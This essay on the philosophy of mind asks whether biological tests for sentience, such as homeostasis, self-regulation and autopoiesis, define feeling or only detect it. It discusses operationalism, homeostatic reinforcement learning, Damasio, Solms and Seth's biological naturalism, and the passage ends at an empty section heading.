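# Biological tests for sentience and whether they change what the word means

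## What sentience means and what a test for it would have to do

Sentience is the capacity to feel, above all to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences such as pain, hunger or delight. Most people readily attribute it to one another and to dogs, hesitate over insects and deny it to stones. Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so people judge by how it looks and behaves. Some scientists and philosophers propose to look for a biological property instead. One candidate is homeostasis, the process by which a system keeps its internal conditions within the limits it needs to continue existing. Another is the self-maintaining organisation of living things. Critics reply that people first called things sentient because they seemed to feel, so a test that ignores or overrides how things seem changes the meaning of the word.

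### Feeling and its neighbours

Sentience has a wider and a narrower sense, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). In the wider sense, a sentient being is one that has any conscious experience at all. A child chasing a ball experiences smells, colours and perhaps excitement, while the ball experiences nothing. The narrower sense, common in animal law and welfare research, also requires that at least some experiences feel good or bad, a quality called valence.

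In theory, a creature could fit one use of the word but not the other. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced a kind of experience without content, which Birch compares to static on a television screen. A creature with only this kind of experience would be conscious, but it would be sentient in the narrower sense only if the experience felt pleasant or unpleasant. That feeling is what matters when deciding how to treat an animal. Birch illustrates this with the example of a drug that removes a patient's sense of where an injury is but leaves the pain just as unpleasant, which would be a bad painkiller.

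Philosophers disagree about what valence is. On one view, it is a raw quality of experience that cannot be analysed further. Peter Carruthers holds that it is a way of representing something as good or bad for oneself without using concepts. Others treat it as a kind of command, roughly "more of this" or "less of this". The disagreement matters for testing because unconscious valence makes no sense on the first view but is possible on Carruthers's. If he is right, a creature could register food as good for it without feeling anything, so a researcher who found such a process would still have to ask whether the creature felt it.

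Sentience is also distinct from intelligence. The philosopher Herbert Feigl, whom Birch quotes, noted in 1958 that machines were already producing proofs, making forecasts and playing games. He used "sapience" for human-level intelligence to distinguish it from sentience. A being may feel pain without being able to reflect on it, or even to judge that it is in pain.

Responsiveness to stimuli is the concept most easily confused with feeling, partly because scientists once used the word "sentient" for it. In *A Textbook of Physiology* (1883), Michael Foster wrote of bringing a stimulus to bear on "some sentient surface", by which he meant a surface, such as the skin, that receives stimuli and sets off nerve impulses. The philosopher Evan Thompson quotes the phrase in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022) and says that being able to receive and respond to a stimulus is a different concept from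 being able to feel. So the word has had a purely physiological meaning before, alongside its older one (the Latin *sentire* means to feel). Laboratory tests can fairly easily establish whether a surface is sentient in Foster's sense, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a crab in boiling water is in pain.

### How people learn to apply the word

Children learn "ouch" and "hurt", but hardly any learn "sentient". Researchers whose work the University of British Columbia publicised in 2005 searched a large database of children's speech and found "ouch" from the age of 17 months, but "pain" only at 72 months. They also watched recordings of 58 children aged four to six having a routine injection. Twenty-seven put the pain into words, most often "ow!", and the other 31 said nothing.

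Adults have to teach children such words without being able to feel the child's pain. The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner discussed how they do this in an essay that the B. F. Skinner Foundation excerpts as *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*. Adults teach "That hurts" when they can see a likely cause, such as a sharp blow or damaged tissue. A toothache usually has no visible cause, so they rely on the child's behaviour, such as holding the jaw, grimacing or groaning. Skinner adds, in another extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that the adult's inference is not always correct. It is still disputed whether the groaning is only evidence of pain or partly determines what "pain" means, as Wittgenstein's remarks on criteria suggest.

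People also apply words like "pain" and "fear" to animals. When a dog yelps and holds up its paw, or a rat flees and afterwards avoids the place, people say that it hurt. Apparent sentience means looking and acting, to an observer, like something that feels. All ordinary use of these words starts from apparent sentience, and "sentient" is the general term for judgements made on that basis. It is unclear how much theory these judgements involve. Birch doubts that everyday psychology contains the philosophers' notion of conscious experience at all, and cites experiments with non-specialists that point the same way. He thinks people acquire that notion by thinking about how the mind relates to the brain, but they were talking about pain and fear long before that.

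Appearances can lead people to see sentience where there is none or to miss it where it exists. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and lay unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed she was unconscious. She later reported, by keyboard, that she had felt pain when they suctioned her through the mouth and had tried to hold her breath to get away from it.

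The opposite worry has a history in experiments on decapitated frogs, which the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published in 1853. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the procedure. The experimenter touches the frog's thigh with acid, and the frog wipes it off with one foot. He rinses the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog now tries another foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface. Pflüger took this to show that the spinal cord produces consciousness on its own. The philosopher Rudolph Lotze objected that the nervous system could have learned such movements before the frog lost its brain. But a brainless frog will also wipe acid from a leg held straight up, a movement it is unlikely to have practised.

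Over the following decades, physiologists slowly came to agree on which movements a frog could still make after which cuts, but they still disagreed about whether it felt anything. Pflüger's English ally G. H. Lewes argued that he could produce any outward sign of sensation in a brainless frog. An opponent then had to accept that this frog felt something or give up the grounds for believing that intact frogs, and other people, feel anything. Klein argues that no experiment could have decided this directly, and that the dispute ended around 1900 because one side's assumptions led to more fruitful research.

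### Tests that define and tests that detect

One way out of such a stalemate is to define the term by the test. An operational test is a procedure whose observable result decides whether a term applies, and an operational definition identifies the term's meaning with that procedure. The idea comes from the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who published *The Logic of Modern Physics* in 1927. Bridgman worked at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, where every existing gauge broke down, so he had practical reasons to ask what "pressure" meant without a way of measuring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his general answer: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

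Bridgman's main example was length. We can measure a house plot by laying a rod along it, marking where the end falls, moving the rod up to the mark and counting how many times this takes. We can't use a rod to measure the distance to the moon, so we have to calculate it from the time light takes to travel there and back. Bridgman concluded that two sets of operations make two concepts, which strictly ought to have two names. He allowed a single name for convenience where both procedures can be applied and give the same number, but he remained wary of assuming that they measure the same thing.

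Many philosophers found this unacceptable. Carl Hempel objected that it would produce endless concepts of length and temperature, when science is trying to connect phenomena under a few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with a further objection. If the procedure is the meaning, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure is any good. We can ask whether a ruler measures length well only if "length" already means something more than the ruler's reading.

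Psychologists took up the idea enthusiastically and immediately met the difficulty. S. S. Stevens declared that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately", which comes close to Foster's sentient surface. Edward Tolman was more careful. He measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, but he never denied that hunger was a feeling, and used the time to study something related to it. The philosopher Uljana Feest interprets the better operationists similarly, as stating provisionally which observable signs they would rely on.

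We could test a creature for sentience by watching how it behaves or by checking it for a biological property, such as self-regulation. The two tests agree about a dog, so it hardly matters which one defines the word. They can disagree about a bacterium, which regulates itself but doesn't seem to feel, or about a lifelike machine that doesn't regulate itself. In those cases, someone has to explain what the biological property was supposed to contribute.

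### Evidence, condition or definition

A biological test for sentience could do three different jobs, and a bacterium helps show how they differ. *Indole Pulse Signalling Regulates the Cytoplasmic pH of E. coli* (2019) reports that *Escherichia coli* grows in surroundings from pH 5.0 to pH 9.0 but generally keeps its interior between 7.2 and 7.8. Because the pH scale is logarithmic, acidity outside can vary ten-thousandfold while acidity inside varies about fourfold. In *Osmolytes Contribute to pH Homeostasis of Escherichia coli*, Kitko, Wilks and colleagues (2010) added hydrochloric acid to the bacteria's surroundings and used a fluorescent protein to track how the pH inside recovered. This is homeostasis by any definition, but it leaves open whether the bacterium feels anything.

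Suppose first that homeostasis is only **evidence** of feeling. Klein calls this a "mark", and borrows an illustration from Bertrand Russell. A card in a library catalogue is a good guide to whether the book is on the shelf, but the card can be there when the book is out, and no one thinks that the card is the book. How good a guide homeostasis is depends on how common it is among things that do not feel:

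odds of feeling, given homeostasis = prior odds × P(homeostasis | feels) ÷ P(homeostasis | does not feel)

In an example with invented numbers, everything that feels regulates its interior, and so does one in ten of the unfeeling things on a long list that includes puddles and stones. The fraction is then 10, and odds of 1 to 1,000 that something feels become 1 to 100 if it regulates its interior. If the list includes only living things, and all of them regulate their interiors whether they feel or not, the fraction drops to 1, and learning that *E. coli* does so too doesn't change the odds that it feels. Steady acidity may therefore help to distinguish a bacterium from a puddle, but it gives almost no reason to think that the bacterium feels.

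Homeostasis might instead be a **condition** without which nothing feels. Feigl's remark that sentience plausibly "requires complex organic processes" is a claim of this type. Birch says many people still accept that claim, though he has come to doubt it. If homeostasis is such a condition, the puddle feels nothing because it lacks homeostasis, but whether the bacterium feels remains open. Settling that would require the converse claim, that everything with homeostasis feels. Ernst Haeckel called the view that all organisms feel "biopsychism". Thompson takes this view seriously but still finds a gap between responding to what is good or bad for an organism and feeling it. Both the condition and its converse are claims about the world and need supporting arguments.

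If homeostasis is the **definition** of feeling, then the bacterium feels because it keeps its inner conditions steady. Kitko and colleagues also studied a mutant strain that lacked its three potassium-uptake systems and could keep its acidity steady only if its medium supplied potassium or a partial substitute such as sucrose. If steady acidity were the defining property, a technician could give those bacteria feelings by adding potassium to the dish. No experiment could show this to be false, for the reason Gillies gave about measurement. We could still ask whether anything in the dish was pleasant or painful, but we would need another word for that separate question.

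The meaning-change objection, which says that a biological test for sentience replaces the concept instead of applying it, is strongest when a biological property such as homeostasis is offered as the definition of sentience. Calling the property evidence of feeling, or a condition for it, relies on a prior understanding of feeling, because otherwise there would be nothing for it to be evidence of or a condition for. It is not always obvious which of the three a proponent means, and a proposed condition can become a definition without anyone saying so. A fair way to find out is to describe a thing that lacks the property but winces, flees, seeks comfort and guards its injuries, and ask the proponent what would count as discovering that it feels. Someone who means a condition can describe such a discovery, however unlikely they think it. If the proponent replies that nothing could count, because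 a thing without the property is not what "sentient" means, they are offering a definition.

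## Homeostasis as a test

### How a system regulates itself

To use homeostasis as a test, an observer has to know what to look for. *Homeostatic medicine* lists four parts of a homeostatic system: a variable, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that checks the reading against a specified value, and an effector that changes the variable. The difference between the reading and the specified value is the error. In negative feedback, the effector changes the variable in whichever direction reduces the error.

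Body temperature is the usual example of homeostasis. A healthy person's core stays at roughly 36.5 to 37.5 °C. When it falls, cells in the skin and the brain detect the change, and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, compares their signals with the temperature the body needs. The muscles then shiver, the tissues burn more fuel, and blood moves away from the skin so that less heat escapes. In a sauna, blood moves towards the skin and the person sweats. This account is simplified, because the body has several partly independent control loops and no single thermostat (Imeri, 2017, *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*).

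An observer therefore shouldn't insist on finding a single comparator. A simpler test is to disturb the variable and see whether it returns, as researchers did by adding acid to *E. coli*. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, so the observer must also check that the system senses the change and uses energy to correct it.

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished a machine that passes this check. His homeostat had four linked units built from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment. Each unit had a pivoting magnet on top, and the variable was how far the magnet swung from its central position. The units sent current to one another, so a push on one magnet disturbed them all. After a small disturbance, the currents brought the magnets back. If a magnet swung too far, a switch kept changing that unit's electrical settings at random until the whole machine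 settled. Even when Ashby reversed a connection, the homeostat settled into a new arrangement that worked. Few people would say that it felt relief when the magnets came to rest.

### Drive, reward and surprise

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned homeostasis into a formula for learning. In reinforcement learning, a program or an animal learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A designer usually decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin instead derive it from the state of the body. Each regulated variable *h* has a set point *h\**, and the drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

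D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before the action − D after it

The numbers *m* and *n* control how steeply large deviations count. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is 1 unit too cold and 2 units short of water, in comparable units. Then D = √(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24. A drink reduces the water deficit to 0.5, so D falls to √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, and the reward, which is the fall in D, is also about 1.12. If the animal had been 3 units too cold, the same drink would have lowered D from 3.61 to 3.04, a reward of 0.56. So one pressing need makes it less rewarding to satisfy another. Real animals show the same pattern. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

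Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when later rewards and deviations are discounted at the same rate, an animal that maximises its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points. The model can also explain how animals correct for a deviation before it happens. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents that learn from changes in D also learn to warm themselves in advance.

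No term in these calculations stands for a feeling. People also use "drive" and "reward" for experiences, but here the drive, D, is a distance and the reward is the result of a subtraction. Calling the 1.12 pleasure adds a claim to the theory, and the mathematics works equally well without that claim.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is a still more general version of homeostasis. In it, "surprise" means −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of finding a given kind of organism in a given state. A state with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in ten thousand has a surprise of 9.21. An organism that stays within its usual states, such as a body temperature near 37 °C, keeps its surprise low. The organism can't calculate *p* directly, so in Friston's account it reduces free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise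 and depends only on the organism's sensory signals and its model of what causes them. It can do this by revising the model or by acting on the world.

Keramati and Gutkin note that one can also interpret their D as surprise. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* applies the principle to every self-organising system, "from the simplest (e.g., a thermostat or a virus)" to human civilisations, and this generality is a problem for anyone looking for a test of sentience.

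### Damasio's claim and the thermostat problem

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio is a leading proponent of the link between homeostasis and feeling. He holds that hunger, thirst, pain, malaise and well-being indicate how well the body is managing to stay alive. In *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* (2026), he presents consciousness as a natural solution to the problem of regulating complex, vulnerable organisms. On this view, consciousness began with such feelings, and thought and language came later. He supports it partly with evidence from patients with brainstem damage.

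Cooperman (2026) argues in *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* that these feelings have to be conscious because otherwise we could not act on them and would starve or freeze. That may be true of hunger, but it isn't true of regulation in general. Sensors in the aorta and neck arteries detect changes in blood pressure, and the brain corrects them all day without the person feeling anything. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, calls blood pressure a "clinically notorious example" of regulation without consciousness. The claim is more plausible for needs that the whole animal has to act to meet, such as the need for water.

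If homeostasis alone were the test, a thermostat would pass. It senses the temperature, compares it with a set value and uses a heater to correct the difference. *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution* notes that people frequently apply the word "homeostasis" to control systems such as cruise control. The thermostat problem is that this test counts as sentient many devices that almost nobody thinks can feel. Damasio and Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, both avoid this problem by requiring more than regulation. Solms writes, "I do not believe that thermostats are conscious", and adds that he doesn't think all living things are either.

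One could require that the variable matters to the system's own survival, that the system represents its own state, or that several needs compete.

### Something to lose

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature but would work just as well if the room were cold. A test that requires the regulated variable to matter to the system's own survival therefore excludes thermostats, along with cruise control. It is still a test of homeostasis, because homeostasis in the strict sense concerns a system's own survival, and people use the word loosely when they apply it to a thermostat.

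The trouble is that bacteria and plants still pass the test, as does an ordinary laptop that slows its processor when the chip gets too hot. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines a system as vulnerable if its inner states affect its ability to regulate those same states. The laptop fits this definition too, because if the chip burns out, it can no longer cool itself or do anything else. The paper's simulated agents also have such states, and in one condition each agent can sense its partner's.

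Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed deliberately building robots that are vulnerable. They thought soft, damageable materials could help give the machines a reason of their own to care about what they do. Such a robot would also need to detect threats to its internal state, as Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains. Man and Damasio predicted that the machines would "exhibit equivalents to feeling". An equivalent could be something that does the same job as a feeling, or something that is actually pleasant or unpleasant. A robot that protects its torn skin would clearly have the first, but we still wouldn't know whether it had the second.

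Later engineering work shows how a designer can supply the stakes. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes agents with internal variables such as available energy, heat and mechanical strain. When a variable leaves its preferred range, the agent receives a penalty. A number λ sets how much the penalty counts against success at the task, and at zero it doesn't count at all. The variables also affect which actions the agent chooses and how much it explores. The fact that a designer set these weights doesn't settle whether the stakes belong to the machine or whether it feels anything. Natural selection set the corresponding weights in animals, and pain matters to a dog even though the dog didn't choose to be capable of it.

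Damasio's 2026 book makes a stronger claim about current AI systems. According to Eagleman's summary in *'I feel, therefore I am'* (2026), the book argues that a system without metabolism has nothing to protect, so it has no stakes, and therefore no feeling or consciousness. Damasio writes of artificial minds, "They have nothing to lose" (quoted in Cooperman). The laptop is a problem for the first step, because it has no metabolism but still has a working state that it can lose. Even if the last steps are right, they make stakes only a necessary condition of feeling.

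In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), an interviewer asked Damasio whether a robot body would make AI vulnerable enough. He agreed that someone could unplug a robot or take an axe to it, but said that humans have a different kind of vulnerability, with birth, growth, decline and death. He still allowed that a machine might develop a consciousness unlike ours. Requiring birth and growth would exclude the laptop, but these are features of living things and go beyond keeping a variable in range, so the test would be for life rather than homeostasis.

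### Representing one's own state

Damasio excludes simple regulators mainly by requiring a nervous system. He told Nautilus that every living creature has homeostasis but that only organisms with nervous systems can represent the state of their own bodies. Bacteria, in his words, are "self-regulated without having a self". Damasio and Damasio (2023), in *Sensing is a far cry from sentience*, likewise argue that plants can detect things and respond appropriately without any experience. Mammals, birds, fish and probably most reptiles pass this test. Cooperman adds bumblebees, whose small clusters of nerve cells are enough.

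A bacterium that keeps its acidity steady is fully homeostatic but still fails this test. The bee passes because it has a nervous system, or because of what that system does, so this is no longer a test of homeostasis.

It is also unclear what counts as representing a state. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, so its shape carries information about the temperature. Keramati and Gutkin cite a principle from control theory that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If a model is enough for representation, then anything that regulates itself well represents its own state, and the requirement excludes very little. Requiring the system to be *aware* of its state would exclude the thermostat, but an observer would then have to know whether the system feels before applying the test.

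Damasio offers a more specific feature to look for, which is bare nerve fibres. Eagleman explains that the nerves carrying sight and sound have thick insulation, while most of those monitoring the body's interior have none. Chemicals in the blood can act on these bare nerves directly, and Damasio thinks this contact produces pain, nausea, hunger and relief. An anatomist can check for such fibres without first deciding what feels. Eagleman finds Damasio's account of the mechanism rich and persuasive, but still asks why this interaction between body and neurons should feel like anything. He says that "feeling" then risks becoming another name for what needs explaining.

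### Competing needs

Mammals normally keep their blood gases in balance by breathing without thinking about it. This fails in a burning building, because the air contains too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that an animal with only reflexes would thrash about and survive by luck, while one that could register whether each move was making things better or worse could change course in time. They think feeling is how animals register this. Solms had proposed in 2019 that growing uncertainty about meeting a need is unpleasant and that a return to the expected state is pleasant.

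An animal also has to decide which need to deal with first. A person with a full bladder may notice nothing during a long lecture and feel the need as soon as it ends, when they can act on it. On Solms's view, the body handles most needs automatically, and people feel those that take priority and that they are unsure how to meet. Requiring needs to compete under uncertainty excludes the thermostat, the loop that controls blood pressure and, if it regulates only heat, the laptop. Ashby's homeostat regulated four variables at once but didn't rank them.

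This test also requires more than homeostasis. Homeostasis supplies the needs, but feeling is supposed to come from the process that ranks them when no fixed response will work.

Researchers have already built programs that do such ranking. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a design in which a separate module learns to satisfy each need, and the modules compete to choose the next action. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) tested another design in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*. Their simulated forager moves around a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Its food and water levels drop by one unit at each step, and it dies if either reaches zero. Standing on a water square also brings on suffocation, which can't kill the forager but makes it less inclined to stay. The program has to estimate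 each of these levels from an unreliable reading.

In the basic version, each reading was correct 65% of the time. In another version, the forager picked the need it estimated to be most urgent and got a 90% reliable reading for it, while the reliability of the others fell to about 57%. Over 11 layouts, foragers that focused on the most urgent need survived all 60 steps in 41.4% of trials, against 19.9% for the basic version. Foragers that focused on the least urgent need did worse than the basic version. On easy layouts, where hunger was nearly always the main problem, a forager that always focused on hunger did as well as one that switched. Switching did better when hunger and thirst alternated as the more urgent need.

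These results support Solms's claim that ranking needs helps a system to survive. They also show that the ranking can be simple, since the program only estimates how far each level has fallen from full and chooses the need with the largest shortfall. Grimbly and colleagues, who include Solms, don't claim that the program feels anything.

It isn't clear that the forager has anything to lose. When it dies, a new trial begins, and the program keeps what it has learned throughout a run of 100 trials. The computer is unaffected. Whether hunger threatens "the system" depends on whether that means the simulated body or the program.

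### Would such an agent feel?

Solms and colleagues think that an agent of this general kind might feel, and discuss how one could tell. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose hedonic place preference as the single test that gives the most compelling evidence of consciousness in a non-human. Zebrafish, for instance, will return to a place where they received a drug that meets no bodily need, and the natural explanation is that they liked the drug.

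Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass if it encountered a signal that used to mean a need was about to be satisfied but no longer does. The agent would wrongly infer that the place was good for it and keep going back. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin similarly: its taste leads the animal to overestimate how much it will reduce a need. But Solms and colleagues point out that an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor that registered cocaine as food would also pass. They conclude that passing the test does not settle whether an agent has experiences, and that this has to be judged from the agent's mechanism.

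They argue from the mechanism that the agent's states have three features. The states are subjective, because a shortage of oxygen is bad for the agent but not for the universe. The states are qualitative, because the needs differ in kind, and an agent that is 8/10 overheated and 8/10 suffocated can't treat this as 16/20 of one general need and deal only with the heat. The states are also selective, because only the needs with priority become prominent. A feeling, they say, just is a state with all three features.

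Each part relies on a weak sense of a word that also has a stronger one. Height and weight, kept in separate columns of a spreadsheet, differ qualitatively in the sense that Solms and colleagues use, but neither feels like anything. Solms and colleagues also stress that the agent can be wrong about its own body, because it has to infer the body's state from signals. A phone estimates its remaining charge in much the same way and sometimes shuts down when the display still shows 10%, but few people would take this mistake as a sign that the phone has a point of view.

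Solms and colleagues also argue that swapping someone's experiences of red and green would not affect their behaviour, but swapping their pleasure and pain would soon lead them to make fatal choices. They conclude that feeling must affect behaviour. Yet reversing the sign of the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's formula would also lead a simulated animal to its death, so the example shows that the sign of the signal matters. Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that the argument only limits what a feeling could be like *if* it is conscious.

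In 2019 Solms made a more modest claim. He accepted that unconscious processes could conceivably rank needs in the same way, and compared this with walking, which doesn't necessarily require legs even though vertebrates use them. The comparison is a good reply to the objection that vertebrates might have managed without feeling, but it is weaker support for feeling in machines, because a machine might rank needs without feeling, just as it might move on wheels instead of legs. Ruling this out would require some reason to think that ranking needs in this way is always felt, but the 2026 definition assumes that it is.

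Solms and colleagues also cite Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who argues that consciousness depends on life. By their account, even he accepts that robots could have real, though non-biological, homeostasis. He says they would lack autopoiesis, a system's continuous production of its own components and boundary.

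## Self-production and functional autonomy as a test

### Two senses of autonomy

A system has functional autonomy if it runs and maintains itself by its own processes and for its own continuation. An oyster stays where it settled and mostly just opens and closes its shell, but it has functional autonomy because it built that shell, repairs its own tissue and replaces its own cells. The makers of a robot vacuum cleaner call it autonomous in a different sense, because it finds its way around a flat without an operator. It can't maintain itself, so someone has to fit new brushes when the old ones wear out.

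Only functional autonomy has serious supporters as a mark of sentience. If the test were acting without an operator, a robot vacuum cleaner would pass and a paralysed patient would fail. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2026), Seth similarly distinguishes the goals that people give an AI "agent" from an organism's goals, which typically arise within the organism.

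The phrase "by its own processes and for its own continuation" is still too vague to use as a test, but the theory of autopoiesis makes it more precise.

### Autopoiesis and the later additions

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced autopoiesis in 1972 to explain what makes something alive. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, subject to two conditions. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a later theorist in the same tradition, calls these self-production and self-distinction. Self-production means that the components' interactions regenerate the network that produces them. Self-distinction means that the components also make the system a unit distinct from its surroundings.

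The standard example of self-production is a living cell. Its chemical reactions make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory does not produce itself in this way, because it only makes cars.

The definition concerns how a system's processes relate to one another, whatever the system is made of. Thompson illustrates this with a cow, Bessie, who keeps the same organisation as she grows from a calf into a milk cow, although her matter and structure change. He also points out that Maturana and Varela's original writings don't mention sentience. They did hold that all living systems are cognitive, but by cognition they meant acting in ways that help a system maintain itself. Anyone who uses autopoiesis as a test for feeling therefore has to argue separately that the two are connected.

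Maturana and Varela called the circularity in their definition **operational closure**. Every process in the network enables some other process in it and also depends on one. Later writers added two ideas. **Precariousness** means that the processes would run down without the network, even if the physical conditions were otherwise the same. **Adaptivity**, which Di Paolo added, is a system's ability to distinguish changes that bring it closer to falling apart from changes that take it further away, and to respond by moving elsewhere or improving its conditions.

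Adaptivity was needed as a further condition because some very simple chemical systems meet both of the original ones. Researchers described bubbles whose membrane promotes the formation of more membrane. Such a bubble produces itself and sets itself apart from its surroundings, but it has no internal metabolism and does nothing in response to changes around it. Maturana and Varela had thought autopoiesis sufficient for life, but few people would call the bubble alive.

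A bacterium such as *E. coli* meets all the conditions. It makes its own enzymes and membrane. The enzymes that copy its genes depend on the machinery that builds proteins, which depends on the genes. If someone breaks the cell open, the reactions soon run down, even if the contents are kept at the same temperature and acidity. An intact bacterium also swims towards nutrients and away from toxins.

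A candle flame is a hard case because it seems to have closure. Its heat melts wax, the wax climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off the heat that melts more wax, so each process enables another and depends on another. The flame is also precarious, since one puff scatters the heat and ends the reaction while wax and air remain. It keeps a fairly steady size because a braided wick curls over as the wax burns down, and its tip burns away in the hottest part of the flame.

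The flame doesn't make its own boundary. Its edge is only the place where the vapour meets enough air to burn. It also doesn't make the wick or the wax, and it can't register a draught as a danger and move away. These are good reasons to deny that it is autopoietic. But Di Paolo and Thompson define an *autonomous* system as one that is closed and precarious, and the flame comes uncomfortably close to meeting that definition. To exclude it, one has to say that closure fails because the wick comes from outside.

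### Measuring autonomy

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) builds its account around this difference. It defines a system as autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints internally while taking in matter from outside. A constraint channels a process and stays relatively unchanged while doing so, as an enzyme, a membrane or the candle's wick does. A cell is autonomous by this definition because, unlike a flame, it makes its own constraints.

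No constraint lasts forever, so a researcher would need to measure how long each part keeps working and how long the system takes to replace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enzyme lasts five hours. If the cell can replace it in ten minutes, it has plenty of time. If replacement takes six hours, the enzyme will fail before the new one is ready, and everything that depends on it will begin to fail too. López-Díaz and Gershenson also ask for evidence from interventions. For example, a researcher could block the replacement of a single part and check whether the rest of the system runs down as expected from the diagram of its dependencies.

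Their provisional list of signatures covers more than upkeep. One is whether a system's stored instructions help to build the machinery that reads them, as those in a genome do. Another is anticipation, which a researcher would look for in internal states that change how the system deals with its surroundings before a disturbance fully develops. The list also includes whether the system can change what its surroundings allow it to do, and whether it corrects its skills according to how they affect its survival. Applying the list gives a profile with several entries instead of a single yes or no.

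A virus on its own does badly on autonomy because it can't regenerate everything it needs to continue. A synthetic, non-living system could in principle do well, because the criterion doesn't specify materials. This makes the proposal an improvement on asking whether something "has a life of its own". But the proposal is about agency, and its signatures don't include feeling, so a laboratory could complete the whole profile for *E. coli* without measuring whether anything is pleasant or unpleasant to it.

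### Seth's argument from life to consciousness

Seth tries to supply the missing connection. He writes about consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the creature, and avoids the word "sentience" because its several senses invite confusion. He defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He opposes computational functionalists, who hold that running the right program is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware.

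Seth's argument starts from perception. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when the signals don't match. Seth thinks the contents of conscious experience are the brain's current best guesses about what is causing the signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, but mainly to regulate the body. A prediction about body temperature, for instance, can serve as a target that the body then acts to reach. Seth thinks this difference helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experience presents objects laid out in space.

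He then argues that a neuron's signalling is hard to separate from its upkeep, whereas computer engineers can separate a program from the chip that runs it. Some apparently spontaneous firing, for example, may prevent damaging chemicals from building up in the cell. Neurons also continually regenerate their own material, a process of autopoiesis, so the work of staying alive extends down to individual cells. Seth uses the free energy principle to connect this work to perception. He suggests that what cells minimise in metabolism and what brains minimise in perception may in some physical sense be the same quantity, though he acknowledges that researchers still dispute what this equivalence means.

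If he is right, nobody could separate conscious activity from living matter and run it as software. A computer simulating a brain would not be conscious, just as a computer simulating rain does not get wet.

The physiology in this argument is stronger than the conclusion about experience. A heart muscle cell can't separate its beating from its upkeep either, yet a mechanical pump can still move a patient's blood, because pumps can be made of many materials. Digestion is different because nothing counts as digestion unless it breaks down food, and Seth uses it as an example of a function that necessarily involves a particular material. The conclusion about experience therefore depends largely on whether consciousness is more like pumping or digestion, and facts about how neurons stay alive don't settle that.

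The theory of perception is also disputed, even by some who like the conclusion. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of biology but thinks his ambitious use of predictive processing is "probably a wrong turn". In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, another commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

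Seth presents his view as a hypothesis, saying that his case is not watertight and "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". His definition of consciousness doesn't mention life, and he holds that whether something is conscious is a matter of fact that can't be settled by agreeing on what words mean. On his view, a conscious machine that didn't produce itself would prove him wrong, whereas it would be a contradiction in terms if autopoiesis were part of the definition.

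Even if the hypothesis is true, a test for autopoiesis could only rule consciousness out. Seth denies that all life is conscious and leaves open what separates conscious organisms from the rest, so finding autopoiesis in something wouldn't show that it is conscious. Seth mentions cerebral organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, as an interesting test case. Their cells are alive and maintain themselves, but the organoids typically have no body to regulate. Checking them for autopoiesis wouldn't reveal whether they experience anything.

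### Metabolism as an explanation

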